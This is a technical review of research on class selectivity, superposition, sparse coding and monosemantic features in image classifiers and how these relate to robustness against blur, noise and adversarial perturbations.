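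The images are also very small. A pattern that repeats every four pixels fits 16 times across a Tiny ImageNet picture and 56 times across a standard 224-pixel ImageNet picture. Blurring away this pattern removes fine texture from the larger picture but may remove an animal's legs from the smaller one. CIFAR-10 pictures are only half as wide as those in Tiny ImageNet. Networks trained on such small images have little fine detail to rely on, so their failures under blur may differ from those of networks trained on full-size photographs.

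Leavitt and Morcos also tested networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Lowering selectivity did not improve performance on these photographs. This is evidence against the idea that low selectivity makes networks robust in general, but not against the idea that it makes them robust to blur and noise, since most of these photographs are hard for other reasons. Ordinary networks also get almost all of them wrong, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

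As with clean accuracy, the experiment also doesn't compare this penalty with others. If stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random units during training) gave the same 3.5-point gain, there would be little reason to credit lower selectivity. The experiment shows that this penalty improves accuracy on distorted images, but gives less support to the idea that it does so by making units respond to more classes.

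Finally, Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that the regulariser is hard to scale to many classes, because each batch must contain several images per class. The Tiny ImageNet batches used to train ResNet-18 had about 20 images per class. Matching that for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require batches of about 20,000 images, each with about 12 times as many pixels.

Ranadive and colleagues nevertheless used far smaller batches on the full ImageNet. Their standard batch has 256 images, so at least three quarters of the classes are missing from it and most of the others appear once. Selectivity still fell clearly when measured on the 50,000 validation images. A rough estimate of selectivity from each batch therefore seems to be enough, at least for a strong penalty on the early and middle layers. They did not penalize the last block of layers, because removing its most selective units reduces accuracy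 more than removing random ones.

### Meta's summary and later work

Two weeks after the paper first appeared, Meta AI published an article for general readers saying that lower class selectivity makes deep neural networks more robust to naturalistic distortions such as blur and noise. The article describes the direction of the effect fairly, and it also mentions that the same networks become easier to fool with deliberate attacks. But it gives no numbers for the effect or the baseline, and it doesn't mention that the experiments covered three convolutional networks and pictures no more than 64 pixels wide.

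The article gives the example of a network in the real world that might have to recognise a cat running away in a dark, blurry photograph, which combines low light, sensor noise and motion blur. The experiment applied only one computer-generated distortion at a time, and with α = −2 the network still misclassified about five in six pictures. Meta AI is also optimistic that penalising selectivity could have practical uses, but a gain of 3.5 points from such a low baseline is weak support for that, particularly when AugMix and similar methods gain more.

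A later review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), describes the finding more broadly, as greater robustness to "natural changes". The only natural images Leavitt and Morcos tested were from ImageNet-A, and they found no gain in robustness on them.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on distorted images. Ranadive and colleagues, who include Leavitt and Morcos, ran the closest follow-up, but they measured accuracy only on clean images. Their ResNet-50s whose penalty started only after the first epoch would suit a better test. Running these networks on ImageNet-C would need no further training and would largely remove the problems of small images, a low baseline and differences in clean accuracy.

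There also appears to be no published test on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. This gap matters because transformers can differ a good deal from convolutional networks in robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* reports that DeiT-S, a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, had a better mCE than a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix.

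The selectivity index would need changes before anyone could use it on a transformer. It assumes that responses are never negative, as after a ReLU, but many transformers use GELU, a smoother function whose output can go down to about −0.17. If a unit's average response is 0.10 to its preferred class and −0.08 to the others, the formula gives 0.18/0.02, or 9, although the index is supposed to have a maximum of 1. A penalty based on the difference between the class averages, divided by the overall spread of the unit's responses, would avoid this problem.

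## Why does lower class selectivity weaken a network against adversarial perturbations?

Networks with less selective units were more robust to blur and noise but less robust to adversarial perturbations. Leavitt and Morcos attacked their ResNet-18s and ResNet-20s with two gradient-based methods, and both reduced accuracy less in networks with more selective units. A mild penalty on selectivity makes ResNet-18 slightly more accurate on clean images, so its weakness under attack isn't due to worse performance in general.

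One was the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The other, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x ← Π[x + a · sign(∇L)]

Here ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and a is the step size. Π keeps each pixel within the permitted distance ε of its original value.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested the link in the other direction by training networks on images altered with PGD. This raised class selectivity but also left some units dead. Dead units score 0 on the selectivity index, so they can only lower an average taken over all units. An average over the remaining units could rise just because the less selective ones had gone dead.

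### How strong were the attacks?

The stated limit on the change to each pixel was 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD step size was 0.0001, so a pixel needs about 627 steps in the same direction to reach that limit. Leavitt and Morcos report the number of steps only for their analysis of dimensionality, where it was 40. Forty steps can change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about one brightness level.

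If the accuracy tests also used 40 steps, those steps could not change any pixel by more than one level, even when the budget allowed more, so the results only describe very small perturbations. A random starting point could put pixels further from their original values, but random changes do little harm. Very small perturbations can still fool a network, and 0.15 of a level was enough in the earlier calculation from noise.

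FGSM doesn't have this problem, because its one step covers the full distance, and it gave the same order. However, it moves in a straight line based on the gradient at the clean image, and the gradient can change a lot over 16 levels. A well-run PGD attack would have been a better test. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used 50 steps of a quarter of the budget each, enough to cover the budget 12 times, and repeated the attack from five starting points.

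Both methods can also fail because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, so the attack fails to find adversarial images that exist nearby. Masking could therefore make selective networks look robust when they aren't. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos made adversarial images with networks trained at α = 0 and tested the other networks on them. The more selective networks still did better when the perturbations were strong, so masking probably isn't the whole explanation.

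The check is not conclusive, because adversarial images made for one network are more likely to fool another if the two represent features in similar ways. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred, depending on this similarity. Highly selective networks may simply resemble ordinary ones less. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, which tries changes and keeps those that work, would be a more direct test.

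### The size of the Jacobian

Leavitt and Morcos offer three measurements to explain the reversal. The first is the size of the input-output Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. If z is the list of outputs and δ a small change to the image, then

Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, and the change in z is approximately Jδ

When a network's Jacobian is larger, the same small change to an image can change its outputs more. Leavitt and Morcos found larger Jacobians in less selective networks, which is consistent with these networks being more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

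However, a larger Jacobian should also make a network more sensitive to noise. If δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the outputs is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. By this measure, the less selective networks should have done worse under noise, but they did better.

A Jacobian could in principle explain both results if the network's sensitivity were concentrated in a few directions. Two hypothetical networks each have four independent directions in which changing the image affects the outputs.

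| Network | Sensitivity in each direction | Typical effect of noise | Largest effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.0σ | 3ε |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5.3σ | 5ε |

Here ε limits the total length of the attack, not the change to each pixel. Network B is less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to an attack, because the attack can put its entire length into the first direction. If less selective networks resemble B, their total sensitivity should be lower and their greatest sensitivity higher. We can't check this with a single number for the size of the Jacobian.

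Size also needs a comparison with the scores themselves. Doubling all the weights in the final layer doubles the Jacobian of the scores but never changes which score is highest. What matters is roughly the distance to the decision boundary:

d ≈ (score of the correct class − score of the rival) / (length of the gradient of that difference)

Less selective networks could have larger Jacobians and still have decision boundaries just as far away, if their leads were also larger. A lead of 3 with a gradient of length 10 gives a distance of 0.3, the same as a lead of 1.5 with a gradient of length 5. However, the weakness of less selective networks under attack suggests that their boundaries are closer.

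### How gradients vary

Second, Leavitt and Morcos calculated the gradient of each unit's response with respect to the image, and measured how much this gradient varied from image to image and from unit to unit. They found that both kinds of variation were greater in more selective networks. They conclude that units in less selective networks take part more consistently, which gives an attacker more units to work with, or a larger "attack surface".

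Evenly spread gradients don't make an attack easier by themselves, although that explanation is intuitive. Suppose a score is the sum of four units, each driven by its own pixel. In one network the units' sensitivities are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and in another they are 2, 2, 0 and 0. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, the score moves by 4ε in both. If the total length of the perturbation is limited to ε instead, the uneven network is more vulnerable (2.8ε compared with 2ε), because the attacker can leave alone the two pixels that don't affect the score.

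Whether units behave consistently from image to image shouldn't matter much either, because FGSM and PGD calculate a new gradient for each image. Consistency would help in a different kind of attack, where a single perturbation has to work on every image.

The argument is stronger if selective units are often inactive, since a ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative. But even in a fairly selective ResNet-20, most units responded to most images. The larger average gradient in less selective networks therefore explains their weakness more directly than the gradient's evenness does.

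### Dimensionality

The third measurement counts how many independent directions a layer's responses use. Take a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If the variances along these directions are λ₁, λ₂, and so on, the dimensionality is the smallest k for which

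(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ 0.95

divided by the number of units n. If four units have variances of 90, 6, 3 and 1, the first two directions cover 96%, so the dimensionality is 2/4, or 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensionality of a network's responses to clean images and of the change that a perturbation causes, which they found by subtracting each image's clean responses from its perturbed ones. In early layers, clean responses had more dimensions in less selective networks. Adversarial perturbations also raised early-layer dimensionality more than ordinary distortions did. They take this as further evidence of a larger attack surface, because an attacker has more directions in which to push the responses.

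However, the dimensionality of a change does not measure its size. If every response changed ten times as much, all the variances would grow a hundredfold and the ratio would stay the same. A harmless perturbation can therefore cause a higher-dimensional change than a devastating one.

The difference between attacks and distortions may also have a simpler cause. PGD computes a new perturbation for each picture, so the resulting changes point in many directions. Defocus blur does the same thing to every picture, so the changes it causes probably have more in common. White noise would be a useful comparison because it also differs from picture to picture but isn't designed to fool the network.

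### Do these measurements explain the gain under blur and noise?

Larger gradients and more dimensions both suggest that less selective networks are more sensitive, which could explain their weakness against adversarial perturbations. But Leavitt and Morcos remark that these networks are more robust to distortions, even though their units are easier to perturb on average. The two properties therefore explain at best half of the pattern.

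The two effects may have different causes. Gradients describe how a network responds to very small changes to the clean image, and the noise in the benchmarks is far stronger. In the ImageNet-C version, even the mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 brightness levels. A network's output can change steeply near its training images and still be correct further away. The effect of blur is even harder to predict from a gradient, because blur changes many pixels together by large amounts.

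The measurements are also only correlated with the change in selectivity, because α alters them all at once. Nobody appears to have changed one while holding the others fixed. One test would be to train networks at α = −2 with an additional penalty on the size of the Jacobian. If they became as resistant to attack as ordinary networks and kept their advantage under blur and noise, the Jacobian would explain the weakness but not the benefit.

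### Superposition as a rival explanation

More recent work looks for the cause in superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's responses, and there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength, then a later layer that reads out feature j gets

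aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small, because few features are active in any one picture. But suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker strengthens each by 0.05. The interference is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the changes had random signs, they would typically add up to only 0.05.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making each feature active less often, which leads the network to store more features. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and overlaps between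 features were about twice as large in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones.

The evidence from real networks is less direct because, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's responses from a few active features, to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. In ResNet-18's last stage, PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while FGSM attacks raised it only to 128.

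Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why robust networks would be easier to rebuild. But these networks' responses may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to summarise whether or not features overlap. Leavitt and Morcos's measure of dimensionality could test this.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy design to find out which features adversarial training removes. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

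The result is striking but nearly inevitable. When each feature is active 10% of the time, about three strong ones are active at once, with values near 5.7, so an average input has a length of nearly 10. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of that length, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value, so a network gains little from storing it. Elimadi notes that the outcome can depend on the ratio of feature strengths. The paper's measurements of interference are harder to interpret because its formula compares the 20 units with one another instead of the 100 features.

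Stevinson and colleagues studied both toy networks and real image classifiers. The toy networks had to identify which of k classes had the most evidence, using m units. With five units, accuracy under attack fell from 92% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. The researchers also calculated which perturbation would best exploit the overlaps between class directions. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions).

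They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of m units just before the output. With two units for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well which other classes' scores an attack would disturb (a correlation of 0.89). With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16. They also tested these networks on CIFAR-10-C, which includes blurred and noisy images. The last two columns below show each accuracy as a fraction of clean accuracy.

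| Units per class | Clean | Under PGD | CIFAR-10-C | PGD ratio | CIFAR-10-C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on distorted images follows clean accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is low throughout. They conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But the same figures are evidence against superposition in this layer being the main cause. Widening the layer until every class had its own unit reduced the overlaps to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points and fell as a share of clean accuracy. The overlaps seem to determine what a successful attack looks like more than how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues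 say only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

### Superposition is not low selectivity

Adversarial training raised selectivity in Leavitt and Morcos's networks and apparently reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's. In both lines of work, attacks also spread a layer's responses over more directions or features. These parallels suggest but do not establish that selective units are robust because they are free of superposition.

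But a unit can have a single meaning and low class selectivity, such as one that responds only to fur, which many classes of animal have. A unit that responds to whiskers and to litter trays has two meanings but could still be highly selective for cats.

Stevinson and colleagues prove that in their linear model, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, because the overlaps between the directions stay the same. The rotation does change selectivity, though. Suppose cats produce the responses (1, 0) in two units and dogs produce (0, 1), so both units are perfectly selective. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one unit responds with 0.71 to both animals, so its selectivity is 0, but the network is exactly as easy to attack as before. In a real network, the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a rotation does matter and selectivity might too, but superposition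 alone gives no reason to expect selectivity to matter.

The studies' findings on dimensionality differ, but they are compatible because they concern different networks and layers. Leavitt and Morcos associate more dimensions with vulnerability in the early layers of convolutional networks, while Stevinson and colleagues associate fewer dimensions with more interference in the last layer of transformers, where ten class directions have to fit. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in transformers without a narrow layer, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not their success rate, so it doesn't contradict Leavitt and Morcos's finding about vulnerability. Measuring superposition in networks trained with different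 values of α would connect the two literatures, but no one seems to have done it.

### Selectivity in a monkey's visual cortex

Selectivity on clean images may also be a poor guide to how a unit responds to slightly altered ones. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in a monkey. They recorded from 21 sites, each covering a few neighbouring neurons, in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Over six days, they fitted a neural network to the recordings, used it to design image perturbations for each site, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and refitted the network.

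For 17 sites, they took pictures from the ImageNet class that the site responded to least and perturbed them to raise its response. On average, a perturbation of length 4.0 was enough to match the response to the class that the site responded to most. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each pixel by less than three brightness levels out of 255. At a length of 10, the sites fired 310 times per second, compared with 216 for the classes they responded to most, and the pictures usually still didn't look like anything from those classes. Gaussian noise of the same length had a much smaller effect.

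The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The sites are probably more sensitive than this, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether more selective sites were harder to perturb, so the recordings neither support nor contradict Leavitt and Morcos. It is unclear how an animal can see so reliably with such sensitive neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that the whole population of neurons, or a later brain area, may correct the errors, or that monkeys' vision is less robust than it seems.

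## Do sparse or single-meaning neurons help or hurt under noise?

A layer's response to an image is sparse if only a few of its units are active. Leavitt and Morcos treat class selectivity as a measure of how sparsely a network represents meaning, and found that less selective networks cope better with blur and noise. Other groups report nearly the opposite, that networks did better under noise when few units were active at once, or when each unit responded to one meaningful feature. Researchers call such units monosemantic, and call units that respond to several unrelated features polysemantic.

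### Monosemantic features in a ResNet-18

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary features from a ResNet-18 with two monosemantic versions. The ordinary features came from contrastive learning, which needs no labels:

1. A program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, its features.
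3. Training makes the features of two copies of one picture similar, and those of different pictures dissimilar.

If f(x) is the feature list of one copy, x⁺ the other copy and xᵢ⁻ one of M other pictures, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σᵢ exp(f(x) · f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

Non-negative contrastive learning passes the features through a ReLU before computing this loss. Suppose a cat has the features (0.7, 0.7) and a toaster (0.7, −0.7). Their dot product is 0, so the ordinary loss treats them as dissimilar even though the first unit responds equally to both. The ReLU turns the toaster's features into (0.7, 0), and the dot product rises to 0.49. When no feature is negative, two inputs have a dot product of 0 only if no unit is active for both, so training pushes the network towards using separate units for different things.

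The other version keeps the ordinary network and adds a sparse autoencoder:

z = topK(W₁(f(x) − b₁) + b₂)

f̂(x) = W₂z + b₁

The autoencoder computes 2,048 weighted sums of the features, keeps the 256 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs the original features from these 256 numbers, and training minimises the squared error. The classifier uses z in place of the original features.

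Zhang, Wang and colleagues froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier on clean pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 66.8% with ordinary features, 66.7% with non-negative features and 66.2% with autoencoder features. When they added uniform or Gaussian noise to the test pictures, both monosemantic sets (non-negative and autoencoder) did better than the ordinary one, and their lead grew with the noise. The paper plots the accuracies under noise but doesn't list them. Because clean accuracy hardly differed, the monosemantic features should do better whether we compare accuracy under noise, its ratio to clean accuracy or the drop from clean accuracy.

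The paper's main comparison uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the noise is added to pixel values between 0 and 1, this is far above ImageNet-C's harshest level (0.38). If it is added after the usual rescaling of ImageNet pictures, it equals about 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is fairly mild. The experiments did not include blur.

The same paper reports a larger gain when training labels are wrong. With 90% of the classifier's training labels wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with the autoencoder and 48.1% with non-negative features. The pictures in that test were undistorted, so the result is not direct evidence about blur or sensor noise.

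### Is it the single meaning that helps?

Probably not, at least in this experiment. As in Stevinson and colleagues' linear model, rotating all the features together would change what each unit means but not how robust the classifier can be, because rotating the classifier's weights in the same way would give exactly the same scores. (This holds only for the last layer, because no ReLU comes between it and the scores.)

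The advantage must then come from something else that the two methods change. One plausible cause is that both set weak responses to zero, since noise produces many weak responses that a threshold can remove. The autoencoder gives the cleaner comparison because the same ResNet-18 is used with and without it, so noise disturbs the underlying features equally. A useful control would be to keep only the largest of the ordinary features and measure how much of the gain this produces.

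Zhang, Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for monosemantic units. They take two features, x₁ and x₂, and the label depends on which is larger. A monosemantic unit responds with x₁ and a polysemantic one with x₁ − x₂. Noise of strength λ on each feature adds λ² to the variance of the first unit and 2λ² to that of the second, which picks up noise from both. They score how well a unit separates the two classes by

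J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's response in each class. By this score the polysemantic unit is better on clean data, and the monosemantic one is better once λ exceeds 0.55.

J depends on the scale of a unit's responses. Halving all of them doubles J, even though the unit separates the classes as well as before. Fisher's criterion, (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²), does not depend on scale. The table shows both measures, calculated from the means and variances in the paper.

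| Noise λ | J, monosemantic | J, polysemantic | Fisher, monosemantic | Fisher, polysemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 1.26 | 3.81 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

By Fisher's criterion, the polysemantic unit is better at every noise level because the label depends on exactly the difference that the unit computes. In a larger simulation with 40 features and 20 units, monosemantic features did better under Gaussian noise. But each feature in that simulation was active 80% of the time, whereas superposition normally arises when features are rarely active. The measurements on ImageNet-100 are still valid, but this theory doesn't explain them.

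### Sparse coding and competition between units

Older work imposed sparsity directly. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, replaced the ReLU with a "k-winners" step:

1. Each unit computes its weighted sum as usual.
2. The layer multiplies the sum by a boost factor that is larger for units that have rarely won lately, so that a few units don't dominate.
3. The k units with the largest boosted sums keep their original responses, and all others become zero.

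In fully connected layers, each unit also receives input from only a random part of the layer below.

A counting argument motivates the use of sparse layers to resist noise. Suppose a unit recognises a pattern of 24 active units in a layer of 1,000, and responds if at least 12 of the 24 are active. It still responds when noise silences half the pattern. If 500 random units are active, the unit has about a 58% chance of responding by accident. If only 50 are active, the chance is about one in ten billion. Sparse layers can therefore tolerate a lot of damage with few false alarms. However, the argument treats noise as random activity within the layer. Noise in a picture can also change which units the picture activates.

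Ahmad and Scheinkman tested small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after making as many as half of the pixels nearly white. The last column shows the average accuracy over 11 noise levels, including zero, calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Network | Clean | Average over noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, dense | 99.1% | 68% |
| One convolutional layer, sparse | 98.4% | 91% |
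| Two convolutional layers, dense | 99.3% | 88% |
| Two convolutional layers, sparse | 99.1% | 94% |
| The same, with a dense hidden layer | 98.9% | 93% |
| The same, with a dense hidden layer but few connections | 98.9% | 64% |

Sparse activity helped in both designs, by much more than scores varied between random starts. Removing connections without making the hidden layer's activity sparse did great harm. But adding a second convolutional layer raised the dense network's score by 20 points, while sparsity raised the two-layer network's score by only 6. The tests also covered only one unusual kind of noise on very simple pictures.

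Sparse coding chooses the active units through competition. The usual method is the locally competitive algorithm, in which units with similar patterns inhibit one another. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give its equations as

τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ≠ₖ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

Here uₖ is unit k's internal state, aₖ its response, bₖ the match between the image and the unit's pattern, Gₖₙ the overlap between the patterns of units k and n, and λ a threshold. The constant τ sets how fast uₖ changes.

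If two units' patterns overlap by 0.8 and the input is the first unit's pattern, their matches are 1 and 0.8. A ReLU would let both through. With competition and a threshold of λ = 0.1, the responses settle at 0.9 and 0, because the first unit inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, leaving it with 0.08, which is below the threshold. Competition therefore makes units more selective for their preferred patterns, as Paiton and colleagues confirmed with gratings and patches of natural images.

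Competition can also magnify an error. If strong noise changes the matches to 0.85 and 1, the responses become 0.08 and 0.83, and the winner switches. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that sparse coding resists noise best when the units' patterns overlap little.

Paiton and colleagues tested robustness only against adversarial perturbations, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. In all but one comparison, an attacker needed larger perturbations when the network had a competitive first layer. This fits the finding that selective networks resist attack better, but the selectivity here is for patterns rather than classes.

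*LCANets* (Teti and colleagues, 2022) adds a competitive layer to the front of standard networks. It reports significantly higher accuracy than standard networks under various image distortions, and comparable accuracy on clean images. Teti's conference slides plot the comparison on CIFAR-10-C for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. But the modified networks were not very robust to an attacker who knew the whole network, including the competitive layer.

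*LCANets++* (2023), a follow-up on sound recordings, measured that weakness. Under the weakest PGD attack, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 2.8% in a network with one competitive layer and from 86.6% to 38.2% in an ordinary network. A network with several competitive layers kept 58.8% accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, both competitive networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. So a single competitive layer improved average-case robustness but reduced worst-case robustness, the same trade-off that Leavitt and Morcos found when they made units *less* selective.

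Competition is also slow. According to *WARP-LCA* (2024), the algorithm typically needs hundreds of cycles to settle, whereas an ordinary layer needs one pass.

In November 2026, Cohen and Gilmore's *ConwayNet* introduced a rule that takes less computation. It adjusts each unit's response according to the average input of its eight neighbours, and is fixed and based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which grid cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Cohen and Gilmore report higher accuracy under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, but some loss of accuracy on clean images. The averaging alone may explain part of the gain, because if noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the mean of eight pixels has only about a third of the noise of one. The rule also makes a network's maps smoother, so the gain is weak evidence that sparsity itself helps.

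### Robust networks with many concepts per direction

If robustness required monosemantic units, the most robust networks should have them. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared the internals of 16 robust CLIP-type image encoders with those of fine-tuned versions and of less robust networks with the same designs.

Many of the robust encoders had outlier features, meaning units in the last layer whose responses are far larger than average. Crabbé and colleagues detected them by kurtosis, the average over a layer's n units of the fourth power of each standardised response:

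kurtosis = (1/n) Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴

Kurtosis is about 3 for responses with a Gaussian distribution and about 510 when only one unit out of 512 is active. None of the non-robust networks had a kurtosis well above 3. The fine-tuned encoders didn't either, yet most of them were still fairly robust, so a network can be robust without outlier features. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training sets produce both the outliers and the robustness.

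They also counted how many of 1,197 labelled concepts, such as "flower" or "swirly", each direction in the last layer could detect. The average ranged from 3 to 16 concepts per direction and was above 10 for most CLIP encoders, so they conclude that the encoders are highly polysemantic. The number of different concepts in a model did not predict its robustness, though, since some non-robust CLIP models had about as many as some robust ones.

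The count of concepts per direction probably overstates polysemanticity. In one encoder, the most important direction best detected "moon bounce", "inflatable bounce game" and "ball pit", which are related concepts. The directions also came from the classifier's weights and can combine many units, so the count may not describe single neurons. The more important limitation for blur and noise is that the test sets contained sketches, artistic renditions, new photographs, unusual viewpoints and hard examples. An encoder with many concepts per direction can evidently handle such changes, but these results don't show how it would handle a noisy photograph.

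### Units that stand for named concepts

Concept bottleneck models take the idea of one meaning per unit furthest. They score each image on a list of named or viewable concepts, then classify it from those scores alone. In November 2026, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues) tested three such models built on the same frozen CLIP encoder. The label-free and post-hoc models take their concepts from text, while the third, DCBM, takes them from clusters of image crops.

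The tests used ten distortions, including Gaussian noise and motion blur. Gaussian noise was the harshest, cutting ImageNet accuracy from 70–76% to 5–9% at the highest severity. At that severity, the highest-scoring concept changed in an average of 82–91% of ImageNet pictures across all ten distortions, so a user would usually see a different explanation for the same object.

The table compares the models with a plain linear classifier on the same CLIP features. Distorted accuracy is the average accuracy over the ten distortions at severity 3. The bird pictures come from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

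| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | Distorted | Ratio | Birds, clean | Distorted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no concepts | 79.7% | 56.7% | 0.71 | 81.4% | 59.1% | 0.73 |
| Label-free | 75.5% | 53.2% | 0.70 | 75.1% | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% | 49.7% | 0.69 | 77.7% | 50.8% | 0.65 |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 0.65 | 75.8% | 35.1% | 0.46 |

The plain classifier is the most accurate everywhere. On ImageNet, most of its lead over the two text-based models was already present on clean images, and the ratios are nearly equal. On birds, the concept layer clearly makes the damage worse.

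Unsurprisingly, naming the units does not help. In the two text-based models, each concept score is essentially a weighted sum of CLIP's features, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of those scores. The result is another weighted sum of CLIP's features, which the plain classifier could have learned. Unlike the sparse autoencoder, these concept layers have no threshold that could remove weak responses to noise.

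DCBM has a non-linear step, a softmax, but it causes another problem. The softmax gives tiny, nearly equal scores to 2,048 concepts, and the model divides each score by its usual spread on clean images, which magnifies small changes. For a photograph of a cockatoo with missing pixels, the top concept's score fell only from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Dividing by a spread of 0.00003 turned this into a fall from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an "American egret". The stored statistics of batch normalization cause a similar problem.

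Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how much distortion changed each concept's score, removed the least stable concepts and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on distorted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points for ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points for bird images, while removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. A unit's stability under distortion therefore seems worth measuring separately from whether it has a clear meaning.

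### Can these findings be reconciled?

Part of the conflict comes from how the word "sparse" is used. Unlike class selectivity, activation sparsity ignores classes and measures only how often units are active. Zhang, Wang and colleagues score monosemanticity by semantic consistency. They take the images that activate a unit and calculate the share that belong to the most common class among them. The table gives all three measures for four hypothetical units, assuming ten equally common classes.

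| The unit responds | Class selectivity | Images that activate it | Semantic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| to one cat picture in 20 and nothing else | 1 | 0.5% | 100% |
| to 1% of the pictures in every class | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| equally to all pictures of five furry classes | 0.38 | 50% | 20% |
| with 1 to every cat and 0.2 to everything else | 0.67 | 100% | 10% |

The second unit is very sparse and completely unselective. A k-winners layer could consist of such units, so its success under noise doesn't contradict Leavitt and Morcos. Competition in an early layer doesn't contradict them either, because it makes units selective for small patterns that occur in many classes. The third unit also has low semantic consistency, although fur is a single clear meaning.

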